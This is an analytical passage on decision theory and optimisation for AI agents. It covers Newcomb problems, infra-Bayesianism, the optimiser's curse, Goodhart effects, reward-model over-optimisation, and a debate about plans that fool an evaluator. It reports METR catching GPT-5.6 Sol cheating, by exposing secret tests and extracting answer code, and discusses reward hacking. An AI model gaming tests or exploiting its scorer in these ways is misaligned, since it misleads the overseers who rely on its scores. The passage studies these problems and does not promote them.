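Meulemans and colleagues also argue that there is a good reason to assume a link between agents. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the shared part needs describing only once. A prior that favours short descriptions, like AIXI's, therefore gives extra weight to universes with similar agents. They prove that this prior always links policy and environment to some degree, but not that the link is strong enough to make cooperation worthwhile in a given game.

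Their convergence results require each agent to have a grain of truth about a universe that includes itself, and to give every possible history some probability. In repeated games where everyone sees all the moves and knows the payoffs, the agents come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each does what is best according to its own beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts them. Under extra conditions, they also approach a stricter equilibrium, in which they share an accurate view of how similar they are. The guarantee is weaker when agents see only part of what happens.

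Agents don't test their beliefs about moves that nobody makes, as in the five-and-ten problem. Two agents may therefore keep cooperating because each expects that if it defected, the other would too, and neither ever defects to find out. EDT also still has its weakness in the medical cases.

### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator who writes as Diffractor introduced in 2020, drops the grain of truth. Its agents don't need a probability for every hypothesis. They may hold a set H of hypotheses without saying how likely each one is, and they pick the policy whose worst result is best:

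$$\underset{\pi}{\arg\max}\ \min_{h\in H} E_h[V \mid \pi]$$

Here V is utility, as before, and E takes its average under hypothesis h. Infra-Bayesian agents also learn differently from ordinary Bayesians, who discard the futures that an observation has ruled out. An infra-Bayesian agent carries forward the value it would have had in those futures, so a plan that looked best beforehand still looks best afterwards. UDT aims at the same consistency.

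Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind for simple problems without changing states. In their Newcomb test, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent takes one box with probability p. A predictor of accuracy α reads the policy and predicts one box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), so a perfect predictor matches the agent's odds and one with α = 0.5 guesses. The agent's expected winnings are

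$$10\,[\,p(2\alpha-1)+1-\alpha\,]+(1-p)=11-10\alpha+p(20\alpha-11)$$

The winnings rise with p when α is above 0.55, so the agent should then always take one box. When α is below 0.55, they fall as p rises, and the agent should always take both. Aryal and colleagues averaged the agent's results over 1,000 episodes at each accuracy and found that it consistently made the best choice. They report that it also did so in Death in Damascus and in the coordination game, where Bell's learners can fail to.

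The comparison with those learners is unequal, though, because the infra-Bayesian agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that it has nothing to learn. Worst-case reasoning also plays no part, since there is only one hypothesis to consider. The agent takes one box because it scores each policy and lets the prediction vary with the policy. Any agent that did this with the same information would make the same choice, including one that used ordinary averages.

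Another of their experiments does test learning under worst-case reasoning. The agent has two levers, which pay 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, the better lever also carries some chance of a loss of 1,000. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent that knew the true proportion both had a catastrophe rate of 4 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for a Bayesian agent that wrongly believed 99 per cent of worlds were safe.

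When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median regret (shortfall from the best policy) of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a well-informed Bayesian. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage is protection against a bad prior, which is a separate problem from being predicted.

### What language models say and do

Language models can discuss these problems without anyone building a decision theory into them. Caspar Oesterheld and four co-authors collected test questions in *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024). Some test a model's ability and have an answer that all sides accept, such as what CDT recommends in a given case. Others test its attitude by asking which choice is right where decision theorists disagree.

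They found that attitudes differed considerably between models, but each model was fairly consistent across different kinds of question. The more capable models tended to favour EDT. There is no agreed answer to judge this tendency against. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4 per cent of 931 philosophers preferred taking both boxes and 21.3 per cent preferred taking one. The models are also two years old, and a correlation across models doesn't show whether ability caused the attitude or both came from the training data.

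A model's answer to such a question is also only a statement about a choice, and the model may act differently. A language model's behaviour usually involves chance, because the same prompt can produce different answers. A predictor can estimate a model's policy by running it many times on the problem, and Bell and colleagues suggest that an environment might estimate a program's odds in the same way. A model might argue for one box whenever someone asks for its opinion, but take one box in only 70 per cent of runs when it has to act. With the payoffs in Bell and colleagues' version, it would earn 8.5 on average, instead of the 10 it would earn if it always acted on its stated view.

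Training could widen this gap. If developers rewarded the model for each choice separately, and the predictor used the model's probability of making each choice, taking both boxes would earn 5 more in every comparison, as it does for a value-based learner. But Bell and colleagues proved their theorem only for value-based methods and left policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models, for later work. A behavioural test would have to make the model's winnings depend on a prediction of its choices, then compare what it earns with what it recommends.

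## Why does a search over all plans favour the evaluator's mistakes?

The learners in the previous section can end up with accurate estimates and still choose badly, because their surroundings respond to how they choose. Argmax has another weakness, which can appear even without a predictor. Scores contain errors, so a plan may rank first because it is good or because the evaluator has overrated it. The more plans an agent compares, the more chances it has to find one that the evaluator has greatly overrated.

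### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They consider an analyst who estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. An option's true value is the figure the analyst would reach with unlimited time and money. Even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors for any single option average out to zero, the estimate for the recommended option will be too high on average.

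Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let V be an option's true value and S its score. Call the option with the highest score "top" and the one with the highest true value "best". They may or may not be the same option. Then

$$S_{\text{top}}-V_{\text{top}}\;\ge\; S_{\text{top}}-V_{\text{best}}\;\ge\; S_{\text{best}}-V_{\text{best}}$$

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than "best", and the second because no option has a higher score than "top". The right side is the error for one particular option, which averages zero. The overestimate on the left therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever errors can lift another option's score above that of the best one.

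The overestimate can be large even with few options. If three options are all worth exactly 0 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the winning score averages 0.85. With ten such options it averages 1.54. The overestimate shrinks when the options differ in true value, because errors then decide the winner less often. For options worth −1, 0 and 1, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives an average overestimate of 0.54, replacing the 0.22 in their original paper. The analyst picks the best of these three 73 per cent of the time.

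Errors that the options share do less harm. An oil company comparing ways to develop one field may use the same guess about how much oil is there for every option. If the guess is too high, every option looks too good, but none gains an advantage over the others.

In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. The top-scoring option may still be the best one to pick, but the analyst is wrong to expect it to perform as well as it scored. That mistake can still do harm if somebody relies on the estimate. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) warn that a popular way of evaluating policies inflates their benefits because of the curse, using the matching of refugees to places as their case study.

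### When more search still helps

Suppose each plan's true value and its error are independent, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The plan's score is their sum. An agent that picks the highest-scoring plan can expect these results.

| Plans compared | Top score | True value of that plan | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
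| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The overestimate keeps growing, but so does the true value. An evaluator without errors would find a plan worth about 4.9 among the million. The errors lead the agent to pick a worse plan than that, but it still does far better than it would by comparing ten plans.

The last two columns match because value and error have the same spread, so on average each contributes half of a high score. The agent can remove the bias by halving every score. More generally, if the standard deviations are σ_V for values and σ_X for errors, and both means are zero, the expected true value of a plan with score s is

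$$E[V \mid S=s]=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}\;s$$

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian remedy. The agent starts with a view of how much plans vary in value and how noisy its scores are, and uses it to pull each score towards the average. When all the scores are equally noisy, as they are here, the correction leaves their order unchanged, so the agent picks the same plan but expects less of it.

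### Errors with heavy tails

The normal distribution makes extreme errors very rare, and the good results above depend on this. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens with other distributions. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, or formally if

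$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X>x)=\infty \quad\text{for every } t>0$$

The sizes of financial gains and losses are a familiar example. Large values are rare in such a distribution, but very large ones are not much rarer.

A plan can reach a score of 10 with a true value of 5 and an error of 5, or with a true value of 0 and an error of 10. If both quantities are normal, the even split is about 70 billion times as likely, because each extra unit of value or error is harder to get than the last. A high score then suggests a good plan whose score was also raised by error. If errors are heavy-tailed, a single huge error is the most likely explanation for a very high score, and the plan itself may be ordinary.

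The next table compares normal errors with errors that follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed curve. True values are normally distributed in both cases.

| Score | Expected true value, normal errors | Expected true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

If errors are heavy-tailed, a score of 100 is almost no evidence of a plan's true value. Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They model optimisation as picking a random plan from those that score above a threshold, then let the threshold rise without limit. If value and error are independent and the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the values, the plan's expected true value falls back to the average for all plans. If the errors have light enough tails and the true values have no upper limit, the expected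 true value rises without limit.

"Catastrophic" here means no better than choosing a plan at random, which is milder than the word suggests. As long as the evaluator's errors are independent of the plans' values, the average result can't be worse than that.

### When the agent is wrong about its errors

An agent that knew its errors were heavy-tailed could still apply the Bayesian remedy. In the example above, it would prefer a plan that scored 3 to one that scored 100. Because the remedy now changes which plan the agent picks, its success depends on how accurately the agent models its own errors. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary distributions are supposed to come from.

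A mistake that applies equally to every plan does limited damage. If the errors in its scores have a standard deviation of 3 but the agent believes it is 1, the agent halves scores that it should divide by ten. It then expects too much from the plan it chooses, but it still chooses the right one.

Large errors on a few plans are worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one plan in every thousand confuses the evaluator, so that its error has a standard deviation of 10. The agent doesn't know this and halves every score. Ten plans are unlikely to include a confusing one, and the agent gets a true value of about 1.1, as before. A thousand plans include one, which gets the highest score about a third of the time, and the average true value is about 1.6. A million plans include a thousand confusing ones. The best of these scores about 33, far above the 6.9 of the highest-scoring ordinary plan,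 so the agent chooses it and expects a value of 16, but its true value averages 0.3.

None of the distributions in this example is heavy-tailed on its own, and the agent has a sensible correction that works for 99.9 per cent of plans. More search helps at first and then does harm, because a large enough search finds the plans for which the correction is wrong. An agent that knew which plans confused it would divide the scores of those plans by 101 and choose an ordinary plan worth 3.4. But the agent would have to judge which plans to distrust, and the same search can find plans that it misjudges.

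### Fooling plans

In 2022 two alignment researchers used the optimiser's curse to argue against designing AI systems in which one part proposes plans, another scores them, and the aim is to find the plan with the highest score. They argued that such a system will find fooling plans, which score very highly because they exploit an error in the evaluator.

An agent that can do one of ten things at each of 100 steps has 10^100 plans to choose from. If the steps include writing messages or code, the plans collectively contain every possible message of a given length, including ones that would mislead or harm whoever read them. The argument's examples all use an evaluator for a machine meant to make diamonds, a goal Yudkowsky had picked because it is so easy to define.

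| How the evaluator scores a plan | A plan that might fool it |
|---|---|
| Enhanced humans think for 5,000 years about how many diamonds it would produce | A sequence of actions that impairs the humans as they study it, so that they stop early and report a huge number |
| A model predicts the world in 100 years' time, and a formula counts the diamond in it | Making diamond that lasts only until the count, or exploiting a mistake in the model or the formula |
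| A humanlike concept of diamond responds more strongly the more diamonds the plan leads to | Making objects that trigger the concept more strongly than diamonds do |

If some fooling plan scores higher than every good plan, argmax will choose it by definition. The researchers assume that such a plan exists, giving examples and calling it probable. Its existence doesn't follow from the optimiser's curse. When errors are normally distributed, the curse is always present, yet a search over a million plans still finds a very good one. The argument holds only if the evaluator's largest errors outgrow the differences between good plans.

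We have some reason to expect this of a real evaluator. The true value of a diamond plan has a ceiling because the world contains a limited amount of carbon, but a formula or a confused judge can return any number. Designers could cap the score at the highest physically possible value, but many bad plans might then reach the cap too, and argmax could not distinguish them from the good ones.

Designers could also try to make the evaluator capable enough to keep up with a strong search, since checking a plan is often easier than inventing one. The researchers reply that this advantage disappears when the search is aimed at the evaluator's own weaknesses. One of them personally estimated a roughly 95 per cent chance that nobody will train an evaluator secure against an equally intelligent search, and a roughly 90 per cent chance even if the evaluator is somewhat more intelligent than the search.

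A critic objected that the argument seems too broad, because an evaluator that gives 1 to a single harmless plan and 0 to everything else is perfectly safe to maximise. The reply limited the claim to plans that the designers couldn't have written down themselves, which are the only ones worth building a planner to find, and accepted that a completely reliable evaluator might exist in principle. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it is a prediction about what engineers will be able to build.

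### Evaluation-child and value-child

The same researchers illustrate the problem with a boy who has been misbehaving at school. His mother can make him care either about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would judge to be working hard and behaving well. The researchers call him value-child in the first case and evaluation-child in the second.

At first the two boys act alike. Evaluation-child uses his mental model of his mother to predict how she would rate each plan, and picks the plan with the highest rating. But she has a crush on the gym teacher and, without realising it, rates plans a little higher if they involve him, so Evaluation-child starts spending more time near the gym. As he grows cleverer, he studies his model of her more closely and eventually finds that if he draws certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, the model returns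 a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child cares about working hard, and scribbling isn't hard work, so he has no reason to look for such a trick.

Value-child can still make mistakes. In one exchange about the story, a reader imagined him learning a little neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hard-working. The respondent agreed that he might do this but said he wouldn't be searching for plans that fool him, whereas evaluation-child searches for errors in his mother's judgement because they are the best way to get what he wants.

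However, the boys in the story differ in how they search as well as in what they care about. Value-child has to estimate how much work a plan involves, and his estimates contain errors. If he scored every possible plan and took the highest, he would be likely to choose one that only appeared to involve hard work, however sincerely he cared about working. His good motives help only if he also limits his search. Whether an agent that can choose how to plan would limit its search for this reason is a separate question.

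Fooling the evaluator is different from reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the device that calculates its reward, for example by rewiring it to report a larger number. The usual solution to tampering is to have the agent judge possible futures with its current evaluator. Rewiring the device then doesn't raise a future's score, because the current evaluator gives no credit for the larger number. This solution doesn't prevent plans that fool the evaluator, because they exploit mistakes the current evaluator already makes. The evaluator doesn't even have to exist physically. An agent could score plans by how highly Einstein would rate them after long thought, and a plan could exploit the mistakes he would make, although nobody could tamper with him.

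### Scores that rise while quality falls

Researchers have measured scores diverging from quality in much simpler systems. In a well-known 2016 case that Kwa and colleagues cite, a program trained on a boat-racing video game got a high score without ever finishing the course.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the first systematic measurements in 2022. Developers often improve a language model by training a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people prefer, and then adjusting the first model to score well on it. To see how this affects true quality, the three researchers replaced human judges with a large fixed reward model, the gold model, and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. As they optimised harder against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*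 (2026) notes the main limitation, which is that the gold model is itself synthetic.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They measure optimisation by KL divergence, which is how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. Let K be the limit on this distance, M the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question, and σ the spread of true quality. They prove that

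$$\text{gain in true quality}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The first limit applies because a model that stays close to its starting point can't select very strongly. The second applies because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest, so the model can do no better than pick the best answer among those. Extra data therefore raises the second limit slowly, and going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion only about doubles it. If developers let K grow much beyond log(pM), they gain nothing and risk over-optimising.

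In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters judged up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues report that the square-root law explains 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. They compare the process to using noisy comparisons to choose among independent normal draws, which is close to the setting of the optimiser's curse.

The normal model explains why gains level off, but not why true quality would fall. Heavy-tailed errors could explain a fall. They could also make a limit on KL divergence ineffective, because a model could raise its average score by 10 with hardly any change in behaviour if one in 100,000 of its answers was overrated by a million points. But when Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too.

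Kwa and colleagues suspect that the decline happens because errors depend on true quality. In their example, the evaluator is unbiased at every level of quality, and true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Scores are noisy for plans worth between −1 and 1 and exact for all others. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from the noisy group, so even the most extensive search ends up with a plan worth no more than about 1, although the errors have light tails and excellent plans exist. The researchers add that a more powerful search might still find heavy tails in the reward models they tested.

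Quality doesn't always peak and then fall as selection increases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. Such a proxy still ranks the answers perfectly, so no amount of selection does harm. The paper also cites work from 2025 that found several other patterns, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement.

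Quality can also stay the same while the score rises. The same paper describes a 2026 experiment in which a changed prompt raised a program's score for "rationale alignment" from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The program had copied the expected wording and was no more precise at identifying defects. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports over-optimisation in several kinds of training and when a system merely picks the best of several finished answers. Retraining the reward model on new human judgements slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less.

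### An outside scorer and one's own evaluator

Most of this evidence concerns a scorer that is separate from the agent. A recent test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much exploiting such a scorer can distort a measurement. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the model's time horizon. This is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer.

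| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. It adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

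The cheating misleads anyone who trusts the score, but it need not mislead the model. A student who steals the exam answers knows he is fooling the examiner, while one who spends the night copying out notes neatly because it feels like studying has fooled himself. Only the second student's own evaluator has made a mistake. METR's results show that a model can exploit someone else's scorer, but not whether it would choose a plan that defeated its own aims.

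Evaluation-child is like the first student. He wants high ratings from his model of his mother and gets them, so he has not failed by his own standards. The same is true of an idealised maximiser that wants only a high score. It has no other standard by which the score could be wrong, although its designers may say that a fooling plan exploits an error. An agent can fool itself only if it wants something, such as diamonds, that its evaluator merely estimates.

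The closest laboratory counterpart to argmax is a system that writes many answers and returns the one its reward model rates highest. Although the evaluator is part of the system, choosing from more answers can still lower the true quality of the one it returns. The system cannot question its own scores or decide how many answers to compare. An agent that could do both, and that cared about the diamonds rather than the score, would have a reason to distrust a surprisingly high score.

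## Would an agent that chooses how to plan avoid fooling itself?

An idealised maximiser considers only what would happen if it carried out each plan. A reflective agent can also consider what would happen if it looked for plans in a particular way. One of the two researchers who warned about fooling plans argued in a follow-up essay that a capable agent that does this will avoid the worst fooling plans, whatever its goals.

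A commenter on the pair's first essay had already sketched the idea as a program trace, a list of nested function calls. In the trace, the agent deliberates by listing every plan and calling argmax, which passes each plan to the evaluator, including those that would fool it. The evaluator predicts the consequences of each plan, but nothing in the trace predicts the consequences of deciding to call argmax. The commenter wrote that an agent that examined that decision would see that the search was going to return a fooling plan, and would reject the method as harmful to its own interests.

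### The argument step by step

1. The agent wants something, such as diamonds, that its evaluator only estimates.
2. The agent decides how to look for plans, and it can predict what each way of looking would lead to.
3. It predicts that scoring every possible plan and taking the highest would give it a fooling plan.
4. It predicts that carrying out a fooling plan would produce few diamonds.
5. It knows another way of looking for plans that it expects to produce more.
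6. It therefore looks for plans in the other way.

The first five steps are premises and the sixth is the conclusion. The evaluator can have serious flaws, and the agent doesn't need to know exactly what they are.

An evaluator can steer the agent away from plans that the evaluator itself would overrate, because the agent never has to look at those plans. Another commenter imagined a genie who hands over a 30,000-word book, written to convince its reader as strongly as possible that it solves a hard research problem. Someone who read the book might well believe it, but before opening it the same person can tell that a book written to convince people need not contain a solution.

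The researcher gives the example of an agent that wants diamonds and is deciding what to think about next. It could work on its process for making them, or it could explore plans that involve simulating hostile superintelligences, some of which would persuade it that running the simulation produces huge numbers of diamonds. If the agent ran such a simulation, it might be fooled. But before running one, it only has to predict the result, and it predicts few diamonds, so it works on its process.

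People seem to plan like this. Someone choosing between three research projects may pass over the best one because they were in a bad mood when they considered it, but this is a mild form of the optimiser's curse and does little harm. The researcher takes such cases as a sign that real reflective agents avoid the severe form without special effort. These cases are weak evidence, because nobody could score every possible plan anyway. A commenter raised this by asking whether people ever decline to consider more plans because they distrust their own judgement, or only because they run out of time.

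If the argument is right, Yudkowsky's unreflective diamond maximiser cannot reject exhaustive search, and the researcher concludes that leaving out reflection may have made the diamond problem unsolvable. This simplification can still isolate the problem of ontology identification, but the resulting machine should not be expected to work.

### Comparing two ways of searching

The third and fifth premises are predictions, so the agent could be wrong about them. An example with invented numbers shows how much such an error could matter. Suppose there are 10¹² possible plans and one in 10⁹ fools the evaluator. Fooling plans are worth nothing but score higher than all the others, and the best of the others is worth 10. The agent can search all the plans, or it can take 100 from a generator trained on plans that have worked before. The best of those 100 is worth 8.

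The full set contains about 1,000 fooling plans, so the exhaustive search returns one of them and the agent gets nothing. If the generator's plans fool the evaluator at the same rate, the chance that any of its 100 plans does so is one in ten million. The agent therefore gets 8 by using the generator, even though the full set contains a better plan.

More generally, let r be the agent's estimate of the fooling rate, N the number of plans, and B the value of the best genuine plan. If each plan independently has probability r of being a fooling plan, the agent expects an exhaustive search to be worth

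$$B\,(1-r)^N \approx B\,e^{-rN}$$

| Estimated fooling rate | Expected number of fooling plans | Chance that there are none | Expected value of exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10⁹ | 1,000 | Practically zero | 0 |
| 1 in 10¹² | 1 | 37% | 3.7 |
| 1 in 10¹³ | 0.1 | 90% | 9.0 |
| None | 0 | 100% | 10 |

The generator is worth about 8 in every row. Exhaustive search looks better only if the agent puts the fooling rate below about one in 4.5 trillion. Even if the best genuine plan were worth 1,000 rather than 10, that threshold would rise only to about one in 200 billion. If instead fooling plans were harmful, worth −100 rather than 0, the threshold would fall to about one in 55 trillion.

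The agent chooses how to plan using its estimate of the rate of fooling plans, but what it gets depends on the true rate. If the true rate is one in 10⁹ and the agent believes it is one in 10¹³, it runs the exhaustive search, expects 9 and gets nothing. An agent that makes the opposite mistake, believing in fooling plans when there are none, loses less because it settles for 8 when it could have had 10.

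Experience alone can't justify the lower estimate. An agent that had checked a million random plans and found no fooling plans could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below about three in a million. That rate would still allow about three million fooling plans in the full set. To trust an exhaustive search, the agent would need a reason to believe its evaluator had no such weaknesses, and it would have to reach that belief using the same fallible judgement.

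The comparison also assumes that the generator is as reliable as the full set. Another alignment researcher objected that considering only two or three plans doesn't make an agent safe by itself, because something has to produce those plans. If one in a hundred of the generator's plans fooled the evaluator, the chance that none of 100 plans did so would be 37 per cent, and the generator would be worth only 2.9. This could happen if training had rewarded the generator for high scores, some of which were mistaken.

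### A mistake by what standard?

The first premise separates what the agent wants from the score its evaluator gives. The participants disagreed about what the agent wants, and so about what makes a high score a mistake.

One commenter proposed that the agent serves an ideal utility function, which its evaluator approximates with rules of thumb. The agent uses the evaluator to rate the plan "score a great many plans with this evaluator and carry out the winner". Because the evaluator is imperfect, some plans should score highly on it but badly on the ideal function. The search would find one of these, so the whole procedure gets a low rating. The proposal also explains why an agent would improve its evaluator, since it will accept a replacement that it judges to be closer to the ideal.

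Another commenter found this tempting but asked what it would mean to approximate a function he couldn't describe. One candidate for the ideal is coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. He asked what he had been approximating before he read about it on a blog, and added that he might later decide it was a bad ideal. He had simpler reasons to distrust his own evaluator, having done things he later regretted and seen propaganda persuade other people.

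A third suggestion uses regret to test whether a plan fools the agent. The agent judges a plan by one method in advance and by another afterwards, and the plan fools the agent if it scores much higher on the first. For instance, an investment may turn out to be riskier than it looked, or someone may be talked into trying coffee and find it disgusting. This test needs no ideal function, but it relies on the later judgement being sound. It would pass, for example, a plan that included brain surgery to make the agent delighted with any outcome.

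The follow-up essay rejects the ideal function. On this view, valuing sweets means having a few thousand learned rules that influence decisions in particular situations. One rule might make a hungry person with low blood sugar start planning to get sweets when sweets seem within reach. Another might make the person's mouth water at the word "sweets". Somebody who lost the second rule would still value sweets. There is no number in the person's head that stands for sweets and that a search could maximise. A search for whatever activated the rules most strongly would probably find something strange that wasn't sweets.

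These learned values influence thoughts as well as actions. In one story, value-child has just started to care about hard work and is standing with friends who are discussing a video game. He predicts that if he stays he will daydream through his maths lesson, so he asks one of them about a homework problem and starts to walk away. He does this to work harder later, not to find a plan that he will rate highly. The researcher describes values as steering the search for plans, whereas an idealised maximiser's utility function is the target of that search.

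If values work this way, they can differ a little without disaster. In the essays' example, two people are fanatical about diamonds, but one prefers pink stones and the other white. Both would make diamonds if they became vastly more intelligent. An agent that wanted high estimates of diamond production would not, since it could get those estimates without making any diamonds.

However, an agent built from many separate influences can have internal conflicts. The researcher gives the example of a person with a taste for luxury who considers buying a golden laptop and dwells on how the purchase will stimulate the economy and help others. The taste for luxury has in effect shaped the plan to appeal to the person's altruism, which is a case of motivated reasoning. The researcher expects this to disappear once an agent is clever enough to settle its internal conflicts by agreement, but the sixth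 step doesn't establish that, because it assumes the agent has a single interest in not being fooled.

The argument works on either account. The ideal function gives "mistake" a clear meaning, but it is hard to say what in the agent's head makes one function its ideal. Learned influences are easier to find there, but we then have to explain when one has misfired. The natural answer is that an influence has misfired if it favours a plan that the agent's own model of the world predicts will not lead to sweets. This answer fails if the model is wrong about what counts as a sweet.

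### Does the planner look for mistakes anyway?

A critic in a later discussion thought the threat came from the agent's own planning component. He described a common design with three trained networks, one that predicts the world, one that suggests promising actions and one that scores the results. A tree search combines them by trying out many branching sequences of actions in the world model, spending more effort on the promising branches, and picking the action whose outcomes score best. Because the search looks for high scores, it will find flaws in the scoring network that produce them, even if nobody gave the agent a hostile goal.

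The commenter with the program trace replied that a planner is a tool the rest of the agent uses. The agent gives it goals such as finding a route to a bar, getting a promotion or making a million dollars. An agent that wants a million dollars has no reason to give its planner the different goal of maximising its evaluator's output. The agent can also reject a plan that is too extreme or conflicts with something else it cares about.

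The two agreed on more than it seemed. The critic didn't expect an agent to tamper with its own mind so that it believed it had a million dollars, because its present evaluator would score that future badly. He was worried about an evaluator that scored counterfeit money as high as real money, or higher.

He also thought that training would teach the planner about such weaknesses. Suppose the scoring network slightly overrates blue diamonds, and an action network, which suggests what to do, learns from its scores. The action network will come to favour actions that lead to blue diamonds. If the agent later finds a bucket of blue paint, it might start painting diamonds blue. The reply was that the action network learns only from situations it has met. If the agent has never painted a diamond, the network has never received a high score for doing so, and has instead learned to favour actions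 that did earn high scores. Neither side offered an experiment, and the answer probably depends on how well the network generalises.

They did agree on one case. The critic described a planner that uses the softmax rule, at a low temperature, to choose between whole histories of the world. Even at a temperature of 1, where a history's weight is e to the power of its score, a single history that fools the evaluator can outweigh all the others. If 10¹² ordinary histories each score 8 and one that fools the evaluator scores 100, the ordinary histories have a total weight of about 3 × 10¹⁵, and the other has a weight of about 3 × 10⁴³. The commenter accepted that this agent would need an evaluator with no exploitable flaws, but thought that nobody should build it.

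He preferred an agent that samples plans from a generator and then scores them. As an analogy, suppose a program trained to produce faces makes 10,000 pictures, and we keep the five that a flawed face detector rates highest. He bet that all five would still be faces. The critic answered that picking the best of 10,000 is quite weak selection, equivalent to halving the field about 13 times. The method is safe only if it takes more selection than that to get a picture that fools the detector.

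The critic's objection therefore holds for some designs. If a fixed loop searches for high scores and the rest of the agent cannot change or overrule it, the second premise is false, and understanding the optimiser's curse does not help the agent avoid it.

### Considering more options

In an imagined exchange with a sceptical colleague, the researcher raises the objection that becoming more intelligent looks a lot like considering more options, which could bring the curse back. The reply is that an agent that cares about diamonds doesn't want to become "smart" in a way that makes it delude itself, because it would then make fewer diamonds. If it can foresee that result, it won't make the change.

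The condition is demanding. In the example above, an agent that picked plans at random from the full set could compare a million of them with only a 0.1 per cent risk of including a fooling plan. With a billion plans, the risk would be 63 per cent. An agent might go from comparing a million plans to comparing a billion through a long series of small improvements, none of which looked dangerous. The researcher who had objected about the source of the plans similarly thought that several people would not be careful enough to avoid ruining themselves if they could edit their own brains.

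The imagined colleague also objects that the agent still has to solve the alignment problem for its successors. The researcher accepts that the agent has a problem of this kind, but expects it to cope because it has advantages in dealing with the problem. The argument therefore depends on the agent's competence when it changes itself, as well as on what it wants.

Another reader asked whether the distinction between caring about results and chasing high scores survives a wide search, since someone who keeps improving their judgement so that they can safely consider more plans will eventually consider a great many. The researcher answered that the difference lies in the motive. Someone who cares about results wouldn't especially want to be given the highest-scoring plan. They might be curious to read it, but they wouldn't try to carry it out, whereas an agent that wanted a high score would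 accept it eagerly. Although the two behave differently, a wide search by a well-meaning agent runs into as many fooling plans as the same search by any other agent, so the well-meaning agent is safe only if its motives lead it to limit or check what it does.

### Is the complaint only about crude evaluators?

Some readers thought the researcher was really objecting to bad evaluators. One suggested he meant simple evaluators that are never updated, cannot detect that a plan looks suspicious, and have to judge an enormous range of possibilities. An evaluator could instead compare each plan with a billion stored patterns and average the results, so that losing a few patterns would do no more harm than losing one of the rules about sweets. Another reader said that a good evaluator would have access to the reasoning behind a plan, and perhaps the system's whole training history, as well as the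 plan itself. It would also reject any plan that made the agent much more intelligent without improving the evaluator to match.

These are improvements, because a plan to make a certain stretch of DNA and release it into a pond may look harmless without the reasoning behind it. But information about where a plan came from is less useful in an exhaustive search, because every candidate came from the same search, so it gives an evaluator no grounds for preferring one to another. The evaluator can only conclude that the winner deserves little trust, which is also what the reflective agent concludes. The two sides are then describing much the same agent, and they disagree about whether to call the part that draws this conclusion an evaluator.

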